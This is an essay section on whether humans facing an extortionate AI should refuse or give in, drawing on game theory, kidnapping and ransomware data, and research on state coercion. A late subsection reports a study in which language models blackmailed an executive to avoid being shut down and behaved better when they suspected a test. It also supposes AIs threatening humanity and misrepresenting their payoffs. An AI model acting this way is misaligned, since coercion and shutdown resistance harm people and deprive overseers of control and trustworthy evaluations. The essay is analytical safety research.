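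In Treisman's models, appeasement is the only equilibrium when fighting is very costly, or when the stakes of conflict are either high or low. In a conflict over the entire future, both the stakes and the cost of fighting would be enormous, so the models give little support for resisting threats.

A defender of strict refusal could reply that the minor AI makes its demand only because it expects the humans to save their forces for the stronger one. If it knew they would fight anyway, it would leave them alone. But to gain this protection, the humans must be willing to lose 40 units to save 5, and the minor AI may reasonably doubt that they are. The humans may do better to admit openly that they will concede small things and to make their refusal to concede large ones believable.

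### Who pays for the principle?

So far the question has been what serves the humans' own interests. Refusing or giving in to a threat also affects other people, some of whom have no part in the decision.

Giving in to an extortionist can harm other people. A family that pays a ransom gets its child back, but the kidnapper now has more money and a better reason to take somebody else's child. Likewise, if the AI uses its extra 35 units to build weapons and threaten another population, the humans who gave in will have helped to arm it. This risk gives them a moral reason to refuse, even if refusing doesn't benefit them.

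It is harder to say whether people who pay the AI are complicit in the harm it does. They don't share its aims and pay only to avoid a catastrophe, so most of the blame belongs to the AI. Still, people can be partly responsible for harm they knowingly make possible. Their excuse is stronger if the AI could easily have armed itself without them, and weaker if they had a tolerable way to refuse.

MacAskill mentions a form of rule-consequentialism on which the right act is the one that conforms to the set of rules that would produce the best outcome if everybody followed them. A rule against paying extortionists plausibly belongs to that set, since nobody would profit from extortion if every target obeyed it. A critic can answer that a rule's benefits are no reason to obey it when obeying brings none of them, as when there are no later victims to protect.

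When a threat is carried out, the people who suffer are often not the ones who refused. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of a country's citizens are kidnapped each year if its government is willing to pay ransoms, and all of them come home. If the government refuses to pay, only two are kidnapped, but both die. Citizens who don't know whether they will be kidnapped could reasonably prefer either policy. If they voted for refusal, the government can tell the two hostages' families that everybody accepted the same risk, unless a hostage was a child or a foreigner who had no vote.

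In the running example, most of those at risk would be people who don't exist yet. They would benefit if a policy of refusal succeeded, because their side would get 50 units instead of 15. But if it failed, they would live with the −40, a future worse than an empty one. The earlier calculation, which found refusal worthwhile if up to 39 per cent of AIs would threaten regardless, treats a unit of misery as no more important than a unit of happiness. If each unit below zero counts double, the limit falls to about 27 per cent.

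Refusal is hardest to defend once the policy has failed and the AI has made a threat anyway. Leaders who then keep their word condemn real people to an attack for the sake of protection the policy would have given if the AI had predicted them correctly. Yet leaders who privately intend to relent may lose that protection from the start, because the AI may be able to tell. If leaders want the consent of the people they are putting at risk, they have to ask before they adopt the policy, and they can't ask people who haven't been born yet.

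## Can one give in some of the time without inviting threats?

Humans who refuse every threat suffer the full attack whenever an AI misjudges them. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested reducing that loss by having the target choose at random whether to give in, with the odds set so that an unfair demand earns slightly less on average than a fair one would. Nobody then gains by making the unfair demand, even though the target sometimes gives in.

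### The ten-unit game

The idea is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, here 10 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose 5 units each is fair. A proposer who offers *x* keeps 10 − *x*, so if the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects p(10 − x). This is less than the fair 5 as long as

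p < 5/(10 − x).

The responder can therefore accept an offer of 4 just under five times in six, or about 83 per cent of the time, and an offer of 1 about 55 per cent of the time. On average, these offers are then worth about 3.3 and 0.55 units to the responder, who would get nothing from them by refusing all unfair offers. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derives the same limit for a sum of any size.

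If the responder accepts an offer of 4 exactly five times in six, the proposer does equally well on average by offering 4 or 5. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, therefore raises the acceptance probability to the power 1.01. The proposer's average then falls from 5 units for a fair offer to 4.99 for an offer of 4 and 4.97 for an offer of 1. He keeps the penalty small because a low offer may be an honest mistake about what is fair.

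A simpler rule is to accept an offer of *x* with probability *x*/10. The proposer then averages *x*(10 − *x*)/10, which is also highest at 5. But the responder turns down half of all fair offers, so even two fair-minded players average only 2.5 each. If the rule is changed so that fair offers are always accepted, the responder still accepts an offer of 4 only 40 per cent of the time and an offer of 1 only 10 per cent. The advantage is a wide margin for error. Offering 4 earns the proposer 2.4 on average, compared with 5 for a fair offer, so it would remain a bad idea even if the responder had misjudged the odds somewhat.

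People also refuse more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In one experiment he cites, responders accepted 79 per cent of offers of 4, 45 per cent of offers of 3 and 20 per cent of offers of 1. He suggests that they may be making up for others who give in more easily. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 70 per cent of the time, which gives the proposer 4.9 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90 per cent of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everybody 3 than by splitting evenly.

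The rule also covers the rock with "$9" painted on it. A player who accepts the remaining dollar slightly less than 55 per cent of the time leaves the rock with under $5 on average, so an intelligent opponent gains nothing by imitating a rock. Nature is an exception, as with boulders that fall by themselves. Yudkowsky notes that nobody should turn down a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain.

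### The costly attack

A proposer whose offer is refused gets nothing, but an AI in the costly-attack case still gets 30 units by attacking. The humans must therefore refuse more often to make its demand unprofitable. If the AI demands 85 and they accept with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 85*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 55*p*. This is less than the fair 50 only if *p* is below 4/11, about 36 per cent.

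If the AI makes the demand anyway, the humans get 15 units with probability 4/11 and −40 with probability 7/11, an average of −20. They can give in more often when the demand is smaller.

| AI's demand | Humans' share if they accept | Limit on the chance of accepting | Humans' average at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 80% | 28 |
| 60 | 40 | 67% | 13 |
| 70 | 30 | 50% | −5 |
| 85 | 15 | 36% | −20 |
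| 100 | 0 | 29% | −29 |

Humans who use the lottery average −20 when they face a demand, which is better than the −40 they would get by refusing but much worse than the 15 they would get by yielding. The lottery is therefore worthwhile only because of the demands it prevents. If a fraction *f* of AIs demand 85 whatever the humans do, humans who use the lottery average 50 − 70*f* units, and humans who always yield get 15. The lottery is better only if *f* is below one half, which means it must prevent more than half of the demands. Flat refusal has a stricter limit of 39 per cent.

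The −20 is an average, and the humans would actually get either 15 or −40, with −40 nearly twice as likely. A trader who faces unfair offers every week can expect good and bad results to average out, but humanity has only one long-term future and couldn't recover its losses in a later round.

The limit on how often the humans can accept depends only on the AI's payoffs, so it stays the same however bad the attack would be for the humans. If the attack left them at −400 instead of −40, they would still have to refuse 64 per cent of the time. Their average payoff after a demand would be about −249, and the rule would be better for them than always yielding only if fewer than 12 per cent of AIs made the demand regardless.

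In the profitable-attack case, no lottery works, because even flat refusal doesn't deter the AI.

### When the humans don't know the AI's payoffs

The humans can set the right odds of giving in only if they know what an attack is worth to the AI. If it is worth 45 instead of 30, they must accept a demand for 85 in less than 12.5 per cent of cases. If it is worth −40, because the AI would be devastated too, they can accept the demand in up to 72 per cent of cases.

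This rule gives the AI a reason to pretend that a fight would ruin it, whereas threateners normally want to look as if they would enjoy one. Suppose it persuades the humans that an attack is worth −40 to it when the true figure is 30. They then accept its demand 72 per cent of the time, and it gets almost 70 units on average. For the lie to work, the humans would have to believe both that an attack would ruin the AI and that the AI had committed itself to attacking anyway.

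Supporters of the rule recommend keeping the odds of giving in low enough to be safe on any plausible estimate of the threatener's payoffs. These odds fall as uncertainty about the payoffs grows, and they recommend refusing outright when the payoffs are completely unknown. If the humans know only that the attack is worth between 30 and 45 to the AI, they have to use the 12.5 per cent limit, and their average payoff after a demand falls to −33.

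They must also consider what else the AI could do after a refusal. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a buyer who wants an unfairly low price. Selling only half as many goods at that price doesn't deter the buyer if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms, because they still get all the goods for less money. Likewise, an AI loses little from a refusal if it can make the same demand of another group of humans.

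### Honest disagreement

The calculations so far take the fair split as given. Yudkowsky doesn't derive it, and he acknowledges that nobody has derived a formal solution to the whole problem from any plausible theory. The humans could use an equal split or the ROSE value, but the AI might prefer another standard.

Suppose the proposer in the ten-unit game spent 2 units' worth of effort producing the sum. Dividing the net gain of 8 equally would give the proposer 6 and the responder 4. A responder who doesn't know about the effort will refuse this honest offer about one time in six. Someone who insisted on exactly 5 would refuse it every time, and two people who each insisted on their own estimate of a fair split might never make a deal if their estimates differed by a cent. The lottery loses some of the value when people disagree, but it removes the reward for exaggerating.

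Yudkowsky's earlier post proposed a way to do this without a lottery. In its example, two players each get 8 without a deal. The first thinks a fair deal gives each of them 12, while the second thinks it gives her 11 and him 13. If she agreed to his split, everyone would have a reason to adopt convenient ideas of fairness. But she can safely agree to a less productive arrangement that gives her 10 and him 11, because he gets less than the 12 he would have had by accepting her standard. Both still do better than with no deal.

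In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In this example, she would get 11 and he would get 12, so both would do better than under Yudkowsky's arrangement. Neither could gain by exaggerating, since a player's own claim affects only what the other receives. Another commenter objected that, for the same reason, a spiteful player could reduce the other's payoff without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's arrangement, players receive less the further they insist on departing from fairness.

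Shrinking the deal seems much better than gambling when the two sides merely disagree about who contributed what. But it doesn't help against an AI that has committed to attacking unless it receives exactly 85 units, because that AI would treat a smaller deal as a refusal.

### Second offers

A proposer who may try again can exploit the lottery. Suppose the responder accepts a 9:1 split half the time, and the proposer follows every refusal with a fair 5:5 split. The proposer then averages 7 units and the responder 3. Any chance that the responder will accept the first offer benefits a proposer who can fall back on a fair one.

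The responder could refuse every opening offer, bargain until the proposer will go no further, and hold the lottery only for the final offer. But it is hard to tell which offer is final. A proposer may improve an offer for a good reason, such as discovering that the alternative to a deal is worse than expected. Reconsidering would let those deals go ahead, but it would also give proposers a reason to invent such discoveries.

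An AI that demands 85 units but would settle for 50 after a refusal is in the same position as this proposer. The 36 per cent limit holds only if the AI will attack when the humans refuse. The humans should refuse every time if the AI might relent, but they may not be able to tell such an AI from one that has committed to attacking.

### Believing the dice

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who used the method on his boss before a performance review. He promised to stay for certain if he got the top rating, with a 90 per cent chance if he got an average one, and with a 50 per cent chance if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. He had offered to publish a scrambled version of the number that would determine the result so she could check it later, but she thought this was unnecessary.

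The humans would need much stronger safeguards. If the AI could predict their random numbers, it would make its demand only when the number would lead them to accept. They would have to draw the number after the demand arrived, from a source that neither side could predict or control.

They would also have to obey the result. Leaders who drew a refusal would be choosing between 15 units and −40, and they would want to draw again. If the AI expected them to ignore half of those draws, the overall chance that they gave in would rise from 36 to 68 per cent, and the demand would be worth about 67 units to the AI, well above the fair 50. A lottery therefore needs as firm a commitment as flat refusal does, and an AI that has already committed to its demand can ignore the published odds.

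One commenter on the employee's story worried that published odds encourage optimists to make low offers in the hope of getting lucky. There is some evidence against this. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, told 425 students the exact odds that a computer would accept each of four possible offers from a sum of 200. The computer accepted the lowest offer, 50, only 44 per cent of the time, but that offer earned the proposer the most on average, 66 compared with 55 for an offer of 100. Yet the students offered an average of 74.4 over 200 rounds. Those who were strongly averse to risk, or who failed a simple test of handling probabilities, offered more.

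These students were playing for small sums, and their mistakes made them more generous. An AI that could calculate the odds exactly would not make such mistakes, and if the humans set the chance of accepting slightly too high, the AI would profit from their error.

### Gambling with lives

*Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's fiction in which children learn the rule. The passage warns that carrying out threats in real life is "much more fraught and complicated". Most people would be appalled by a government that used a random number to decide whether to let an attack happen.

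Anyone who accepts flat refusal has less reason to object to the lottery, since the lottery prevents some attacks that would follow a flat refusal. If the odds are right, it does this without making threats profitable. A cautious government might still prefer flat refusal because it leaves more room for error. The AI expects only 30 units from threatening people who always refuse, but almost 50 from threatening people who give in as often as the rule allows.

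People who think leaders should give in once a threat has arrived will object to both policies, and more strongly to the lottery. Leaders who refuse on principle can say they would never give in to an extortionist. Leaders who follow the lottery admit that giving in can be acceptable, so they would have to tell the survivors that they could have agreed to 15 units but refused because of a random number.

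Lotteries are easier to defend when they share out a benefit that not everyone can have. If a kidnapping costs a gang the equivalent of $30,000 and it demands a ransom of $100,000, a government can make kidnapping unprofitable by paying in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. Choosing those cases at random gives every hostage the same chance, however influential the family. But in an attack on all of humanity, everyone wins or loses together, so the lottery has no benefit to share out and only limits what the AI can expect to gain.

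Governments can also be unpredictable without drawing lots. A threatener who doesn't know whether a cabinet will panic faces something like a lottery, and citizens may find that easier to accept than a deliberate draw. However, nobody has set the odds, so the chance of giving in may be too high to deter the threat or lower than it needs to be.

### When both sides can destroy each other

The rule allows more concessions when carrying out the threat would also ruin the threatener. In one version of the game of chicken, a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth 2 to each driver. A driver facing someone who has committed to going straight can then swerve up to 97 per cent of the time without making that commitment better than the coin toss. But over ten such encounters,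 swerving 97 per cent of the time would carry about a one in four chance of at least one crash.

When an attack would leave both the humans and the AI at −40, the humans can accept a demand for 85 up to 72 per cent of the time without inviting it. If the AI makes the demand anyway, they average just below zero. More destructive weapons would let the humans refuse less often, but each refusal would do them more harm. If an attack left both sides at −1,000, they would need to refuse only about 3 per cent of the time, but their average would fall to about −18. As the weapons become more destructive, the average approaches −20, which is 35 less than the 15 the humans would get by yielding.

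The most worrying case is an honest disagreement between two heavily armed sides. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Once committed, neither can use a lottery.

Suppose instead that the AI has committed to demanding 60 units, while the humans think its fair share is 40 and are still free to respond. If a breakdown leaves both sides at −40, the humans should, under the rule, refuse slightly more than 20 per cent of the time. A sincere disagreement over 20 units would then create a one in five chance of devastating both sides. If a breakdown meant only living apart, a refusal would lose the two sides a total of 20 units, which is the whole gain from cooperation.

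## Does refusing to pay deter threats in practice?

The evidence on how people respond to threats comes from laboratory bargaining, kidnapping, computer crime, disputes between states and tests of language models. Nearly all of it concerns limited, familiar and repeatable threats. It is therefore relevant to the claim that a reputation for refusing protects people, but hardly to a single threat against the whole future.

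### How far a better fallback moves the bargain

We can first ask whether people's agreements follow their fallbacks as closely as Nash's formula predicts. Under the formula, a party's share changes by half a unit for each unit of change in either party's fallback.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain over a sum of money with a series of different partners. Both partners knew the fallbacks, which varied at random between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum. When the fallbacks changed, agreements moved only about half as far as the formula predicts.

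One possible reason is that people ignore an advantage they got by luck. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) therefore had 176 people, mostly students, earn their fallbacks. The participants spent five minutes turning letters into numbers for 15 pence a word, then bargained in pairs over £10. Some pairs played Nash's demand game, making one demand each, and the rest had two minutes to exchange offers. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned a fallback of more than £5 and would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split.

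The table shows how strongly the results responded to the fallbacks, as a percentage of the response Nash's formula predicts. The 2017 figures cover the pairs that reached agreement.

| Fallbacks | One demand each | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random, never above half the sum (2013) | About 40% | About 60% |
| Earned, neither above half the sum (2017) | 25% | 68% |
| Earned, one above half the sum (2017) | 72% | 87% |

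Earning the fallback made no obvious difference, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Whether an equal split cost the stronger person money mattered much more. When it cost neither person money, 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent of those in free bargaining were exactly equal. When it cost the stronger person money, those figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. In free bargaining, the stronger person then used the advantage about as fully as the theory predicts.

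In the costly-attack case, the AI's fallback of 30 is less than half of the 100 units. If the two sides responded like the people in the 2017 experiment, the humans would get about 26 units after free bargaining and 41 in the demand game, compared with 15 under the Nash solution. These figures are rough, because nobody in the laboratory could end up with a negative payoff. In the profitable-attack case, the AI's fallback is 60, so an equal split would give it 10 units less than its fallback. Judging by the experiments, the humans have much less reason to hope for an equal split in this case.

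Fairness may explain only part of these results. Anbarci and Feltovich found that a simple model of people who care about each other's payoffs could explain their main results from 2013, while risk aversion could not. But half is also the easiest number for two strangers to guess, which matters most when each has only one chance to name a demand. The pull of the equal split was strongest in that case, and fairness alone would not easily explain why it weakened so much when people could exchange offers.

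In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer found a stronger attachment to equality. Many of their pairs split the money equally even though one partner could have had around 80 per cent by refusing to agree. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that these people bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement. Embarrassment may have stopped the stronger partner from demanding more, and an AI might not feel embarrassed.

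In all these experiments, the stronger person had a better fallback but could not hurt anybody. In *Contributions, threats, and bargaining*, Feltovich and Nicholas (2025) plan a trial with 600 people to compare the influence of a good fallback and a large contribution to the shared sum. They use a coin toss so that the partner who contributes more sometimes has the worse fallback. Their "threat" is also just the money a person keeps if the talks fail.

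### A weapon that hurts its owner

One experiment comes close to the costly-attack case. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) recruited 742 people online and gave each pair a minute to agree on how to divide 100 tokens. If a pair failed to agree, each partner received a known fallback of between 30 and 60 tokens. In some groups, one partner could also press a red button after a failed negotiation, leaving the other with nothing and themselves with 9 tokens.

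Suppose the fallbacks are 60 tokens for the unarmed partner and 30 for the owner of the button. Nash's formula divides the tokens 65/35 without the button. If the owner could commit to pressing it, the threat point would be (0, 9) and the owner would get 54.5 tokens, 19.5 more. But the owner could not commit, and the pairs changed every round, so pressing the button brought no later advantage. The button should therefore have changed nothing between selfish, rational players.

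Neither prediction was right. Owners of the button did not generally earn more than people without one, but their partners earned considerably less. Some owners pressed the button and hurt both sides, which Heinicke and colleagues suggest could be explained by spite or a flash of anger. The button also led to more agreements, mainly in rounds where the two fallbacks added up to more than 100 tokens and the pair would have done better not to agree. The partners without a button seem to have accepted these deals to keep the owner from pressing it.

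In another version, the owner had to arm the button before using it and could do so during the talks, in full view of the partner. Total earnings fell even more. Owners gained only when they armed the button against a partner who was bargaining especially hard.

This mildly supports the view that a threat without commitment rarely benefits whoever makes it. But refusing was still risky, because participants sometimes carried out threats even when doing so was irrational. The stakes were only a few dollars, however, and people may be more willing to act on spite when it costs them so little. An AI might also lack spite, or be much better able to commit itself to a threat.

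### Kidnapping

The best-known policy of refusal began at a press conference in March 1973. Terrorists in Khartoum were holding several diplomats, and when a reporter asked about their demands, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard the news and within hours had killed two Americans and a Belgian. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Nixon's answer to that specific question then became general policy.

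Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) provide the clearest evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping, in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often each made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the usual rate of kidnapping to shift at unknown dates. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

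Brian Jenkins reached a more sceptical conclusion when he reviewed 45 years of kidnappings for RAND. Earlier research had found little evidence that the American policy deterred anyone, and most newer research also cast doubt on it, though one study suggested that it did deter kidnappers. In the 1970s, RAND researchers had found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether further political kidnappings occurred. They noticed that kidnappers benefited even when nobody met their demands, because they gained publicity and threw governments into crisis.

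A kidnapper who wants publicity is like the AI in the profitable-attack case. Refusing to pay him lowers his reward, but he may still do better by taking a hostage than by not taking one. A gang that wants only money gains nothing from publicity, so one would expect refusal to deter it more. An average over both kinds of kidnapper could easily hide this difference.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* compares countries and finds no clear link between ransom policy and the number of hostages. It counts 225 American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British hostages taken since 2001. Britain refuses to pay and France has reportedly paid, yet the two countries, which have similar populations, had almost the same number of hostages. New America attributes kidnapping mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

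Totals like these can't show whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers, because countries differ in how many of their citizens work in dangerous places and how much attention those citizens attract when captured. Todd Sandler, one of the economists behind the 2016 estimates, has argued that Americans would be the favourite target under any policy and that paying would have made matters worse. Testing the policy's effect would mean comparing the number of Americans taken with the number who would have been taken if Washington had paid, which nobody can observe.

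Secret payments make the comparison harder still. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that European governments deny paying ransoms despite plenty of evidence that they do, and that families routinely pay ransoms themselves. A kidnapper may therefore expect money for a hostage whose government refuses to pay. If researchers count such a country as one that doesn't pay, refusal will look less effective than it is. The Council also mentions evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls it largely anecdotal.

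Brandt and his colleagues partly avoid these problems by following groups of countries over time. But a kidnapping group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages, even if the concessions don't encourage more kidnapping. People may also credit refusal with a decline that had other causes. HSToday describes how kidnappings in Latin America declined after governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally, and embassy takeovers declined as embassies became heavily fortified. Governments were becoming more resistant to demands at the same time, so refusal seemed to have worked.

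Refusing to pay makes hostages much less likely to come home. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three Britons and one in four Americans. If concessions raise kidnappings by the full 87 per cent, an assumption that favours refusal, a country that would have had 100 hostages by refusing would have 187 by paying. At the American and European rates of release, 75 people would not come home under refusal, compared with about 37 under payment. Kidnappings would have to rise to 3.75 times their number under refusal before as many hostages failed to come home under payment.

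This calculation assumes that policy alone explains the difference in release rates, which is doubtful. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates took only eight of the Americans in New America's data, and captors may have wanted to kill Americans for reasons other than ransom policy. The calculation also leaves out the suffering of the extra 87 hostages and whatever the kidnappers do with the money. Ransoms made up no more than about 4 per cent of the Islamic State group's income in 2014, according to New America, but they are an important source of funds for groups in the Sahel and northern Nigeria.

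Governments can also defend refusal without claiming that it deters anybody. Releasing convicted prisoners undermines the courts, and other political concessions let kidnappers influence policies that voters should decide. A government that refuses for these reasons accepts a loss on principle, as does someone who won't help an extortionist harm others.

The kidnapping evidence makes it plausible that paying ransoms encourages some further kidnappings. It gives little support to the stronger claim that kidnappers leave people alone once they know a government will refuse to pay.

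### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. They attack so many victims that they should respond to changes in the average chance of payment. Coveware, a company that negotiates with them, reported that the share of its cases in which the victim paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. But attacks increased in the second half of 2024, even as payments declined.

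Attacks may cost the gangs little, which would explain why refusal hurts them without stopping them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack costs a gang $10,000 and the gang demands $200,000. If 85 per cent of victims pay, it expects $170,000 per attack, and if 23 per cent pay, it still expects $46,000. Attacking stops being worthwhile only when fewer than one victim in twenty pays. This threshold is the same kind of limit as in the lottery for giving in, and victims who act separately have no way to keep the payment rate below it.

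A legal ban could bring the rate down further. North Carolina and Florida already forbid public bodies to pay, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans to do the same for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Even if a ban worked perfectly for hospitals and councils, the gangs might turn to private companies, so fewer attacks on the public sector would not prove that the total had fallen. The government would also face great pressure to make an exception for a hospital that couldn't treat its patients.

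Payments have also declined because companies keep better backups, and because police operations have broken up major gangs and given victims reason to doubt that criminals will keep their promises. The figures are good evidence that victims can reduce what extortion earns, but they don't show how much of the reduction came from a policy of refusing to pay.

### Threats between states

Governments often defend costly wars by appealing to reputation. Harry Truman said that a failure to respond in Korea would be an open invitation to aggression elsewhere. Political scientists dispute whether other states draw such lessons. Daryl Press argues that leaders judge an opponent's credibility by its present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it backed down in the past.

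Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, asks when states act as though reputation matters. Using data on more than 200 coercive threats, he finds that states give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges, as the reputational argument predicts.

It may also help to explain why strong states so often fail to coerce weak ones, the puzzle behind *Goliath's Curse*. A powerful state can't easily promise not to make a second demand, so the weaker state may fight over the first even though it expects to lose. A commentary for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, cites one rival explanation, Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman's argument that American concern about civilian deaths lets opponents hamper military operations by putting civilians in harm's way.

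Data on threats, like the kidnapping figures, leave out cases that never happened. If a state is so well known for refusing that no one threatens it, the data don't record that success. The recorded threats come disproportionately from challengers who expected the target to yield or didn't care whether it would. Sechser's evidence can therefore show how threatened states behave, but it can't measure how many threats a policy of refusal prevents.

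His finding is still the most relevant of this evidence to a single final threat, and it is bad for the humans. If governments usually give in when they see no further challenges ahead, an AI that studied their record would expect them to give in to one demand that settled the whole future. The humans could change that expectation only by giving the AI some other reason to believe they would refuse. If the AI would keep its weapon and could make new demands later, the same finding suggests that the humans would resist more.

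### Threats made by language models

Researchers have also tested whether language models will make threats of their own. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), sixteen models from several developers each worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from messages that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

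The researchers arranged the scenario so that the model had few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use, so the rates aren't estimates of how often a deployed model would threaten anybody. The results show that models trained to be helpful could identify a threat, reason that it served their goals and make it without anyone suggesting it. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

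Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. A low score may therefore mean that a model is unwilling to blackmail people, or only that it recognised the test.

This became more important as the scores improved. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed far less of this behaviour but often remarked that it was probably being tested. In 2026, Anthropic researchers studied an early version of the model that still sometimes resorted to blackmail, although the released version rarely did so in the same scenario. Strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation made blackmail more common, and strengthening one associated with calm made it rarer. Such experiments are more informative than a score alone because they begin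 to show what produces the threat.

The most useful experiment on whether refusal deters threats would vary what the model knows about the executive it could blackmail. In some runs he would have a record of reporting every blackmailer to the police, and in others a record of quietly paying them. If the model threatened him only when he had a record of paying, a policy of refusal would have some deterrent effect on it. If it threatened him equally often in both cases, it would be behaving like the AIs that make their demands whatever humans do. The 2025 scenarios varied the model's goals and the danger to it, but not the executive's reputation, so they can't distinguish between these two kinds of AI.

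## How much is lost when threats are carried out, and can the loss be avoided?

Refusing to pay ransoms does not deter every kidnapper, and some hostages die when their governments refuse. Groups bargaining over the long-term future could carry out threats on a vastly larger scale. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that such threats could cancel most of what people with different values would gain by trading.

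Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and they doubt that most people will ever agree on which futures those are. They place more hope in trade. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant and recognisably human society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some groups could share the same resources. If one valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they could build a society with plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent advisers to make such deals easier, partly by drawing up contracts that nobody can break.

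Trade achieves less when each group wants as much as possible of something the other doesn't value. For example, two religions that each want to fill the galaxies with worship of their own god have little to offer each other.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she commits herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Alice could use an unbreakable contract to convince Bob that she wouldn't relent.

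### Why a small share of resources can matter so much

In the costly-attack case, the AI gives up 10 units to do the humans 80 units of harm, or eight units of harm for each unit it gives up. Suppose executed threats across the whole future do harm at this rate, and the available resources would produce 100 units of value if nobody carried out a threat. If executed threats use up 1 per cent of the resources, the rest produce 99 units and the threats destroy 8 of them, leaving 91. At 5 per cent, 55 units are left, and at just over 11 per cent, none are left.

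The loss depends heavily on how much harm executed threats do per unit of resources. If each unit did 100 units of harm, using 1 per cent of all resources this way would make the future slightly worse than an empty one. If each unit did only one unit of harm, executed threats would have to use a quarter of all resources to cancel half of the future's value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why the rate might be high. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things of the same size. There may be a limit to how good a future can be but none to how bad it can be. Some terrible things may also take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. A threatener has a reason to look for those things, since it wants to use as few resources as possible to do what its target most wants to prevent.

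### Which kinds of value are most exposed

The damage also depends on how value adds up. On an unbounded view, each additional good thing adds the same amount of value. On a view that is bounded above, value approaches a limit, and near it more good things add almost nothing. Some bounded views subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limit to the result, while others apply the limit to the good alone and then subtract the bad.

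Suppose a group could produce 10,000 units of good things, by its own standards, if it used all the resources ideally. It controls a tenth of them, so it produces 1,000 units. Someone else uses 2 per cent of all the resources to carry out threats against the group. This produces 200 units of bad things, equivalent to 10,000 if bad things weigh fifty times as much as good things. On the bounded views, good things stop adding value at 100 units. The numbers are made up, but the last column gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts on whether a mostly great future is likely.

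| View of value | Without threats | With executed threats | Mostly great future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, good and bad weigh the same | 1,000 of a possible 10,000 | 800 | Uncertain |
| Unbounded, bad weighs more | 1,000 of a possible 10,000 | −9,000 | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, counted together, same weight | 100 of a possible 100 | 100 | Likely |
| Bounded above, counted together, bad weighs more | 100 of a possible 100 | −9,000, or the lowest value the view allows | Unlikely |
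| Bounded above, counted apart, bad things limited to −100 | 100 of a possible 100 | 0 | Unlikely, at most zero overall |
| Bounded above, counted apart, no limit on bad things | 100 of a possible 100 | −100 | Unlikely, probably worse than nothing |

When the group counts good and bad things together at the same weight, it has a net 800 units, far more than it needs to reach the limit. When it counts them separately, the first 100 units of good things bring it to the limit, and the other 900 can't offset any of the bad ones. In the first row, threats cause only a small part of the shortfall. The group falls short mainly because it controls a tenth of the resources, and trade does little for groups that always want more.

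Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody carried out such threats, the world would fall short of a mostly great future only on the unbounded views. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent these threats, even if prevention requires sacrifices.

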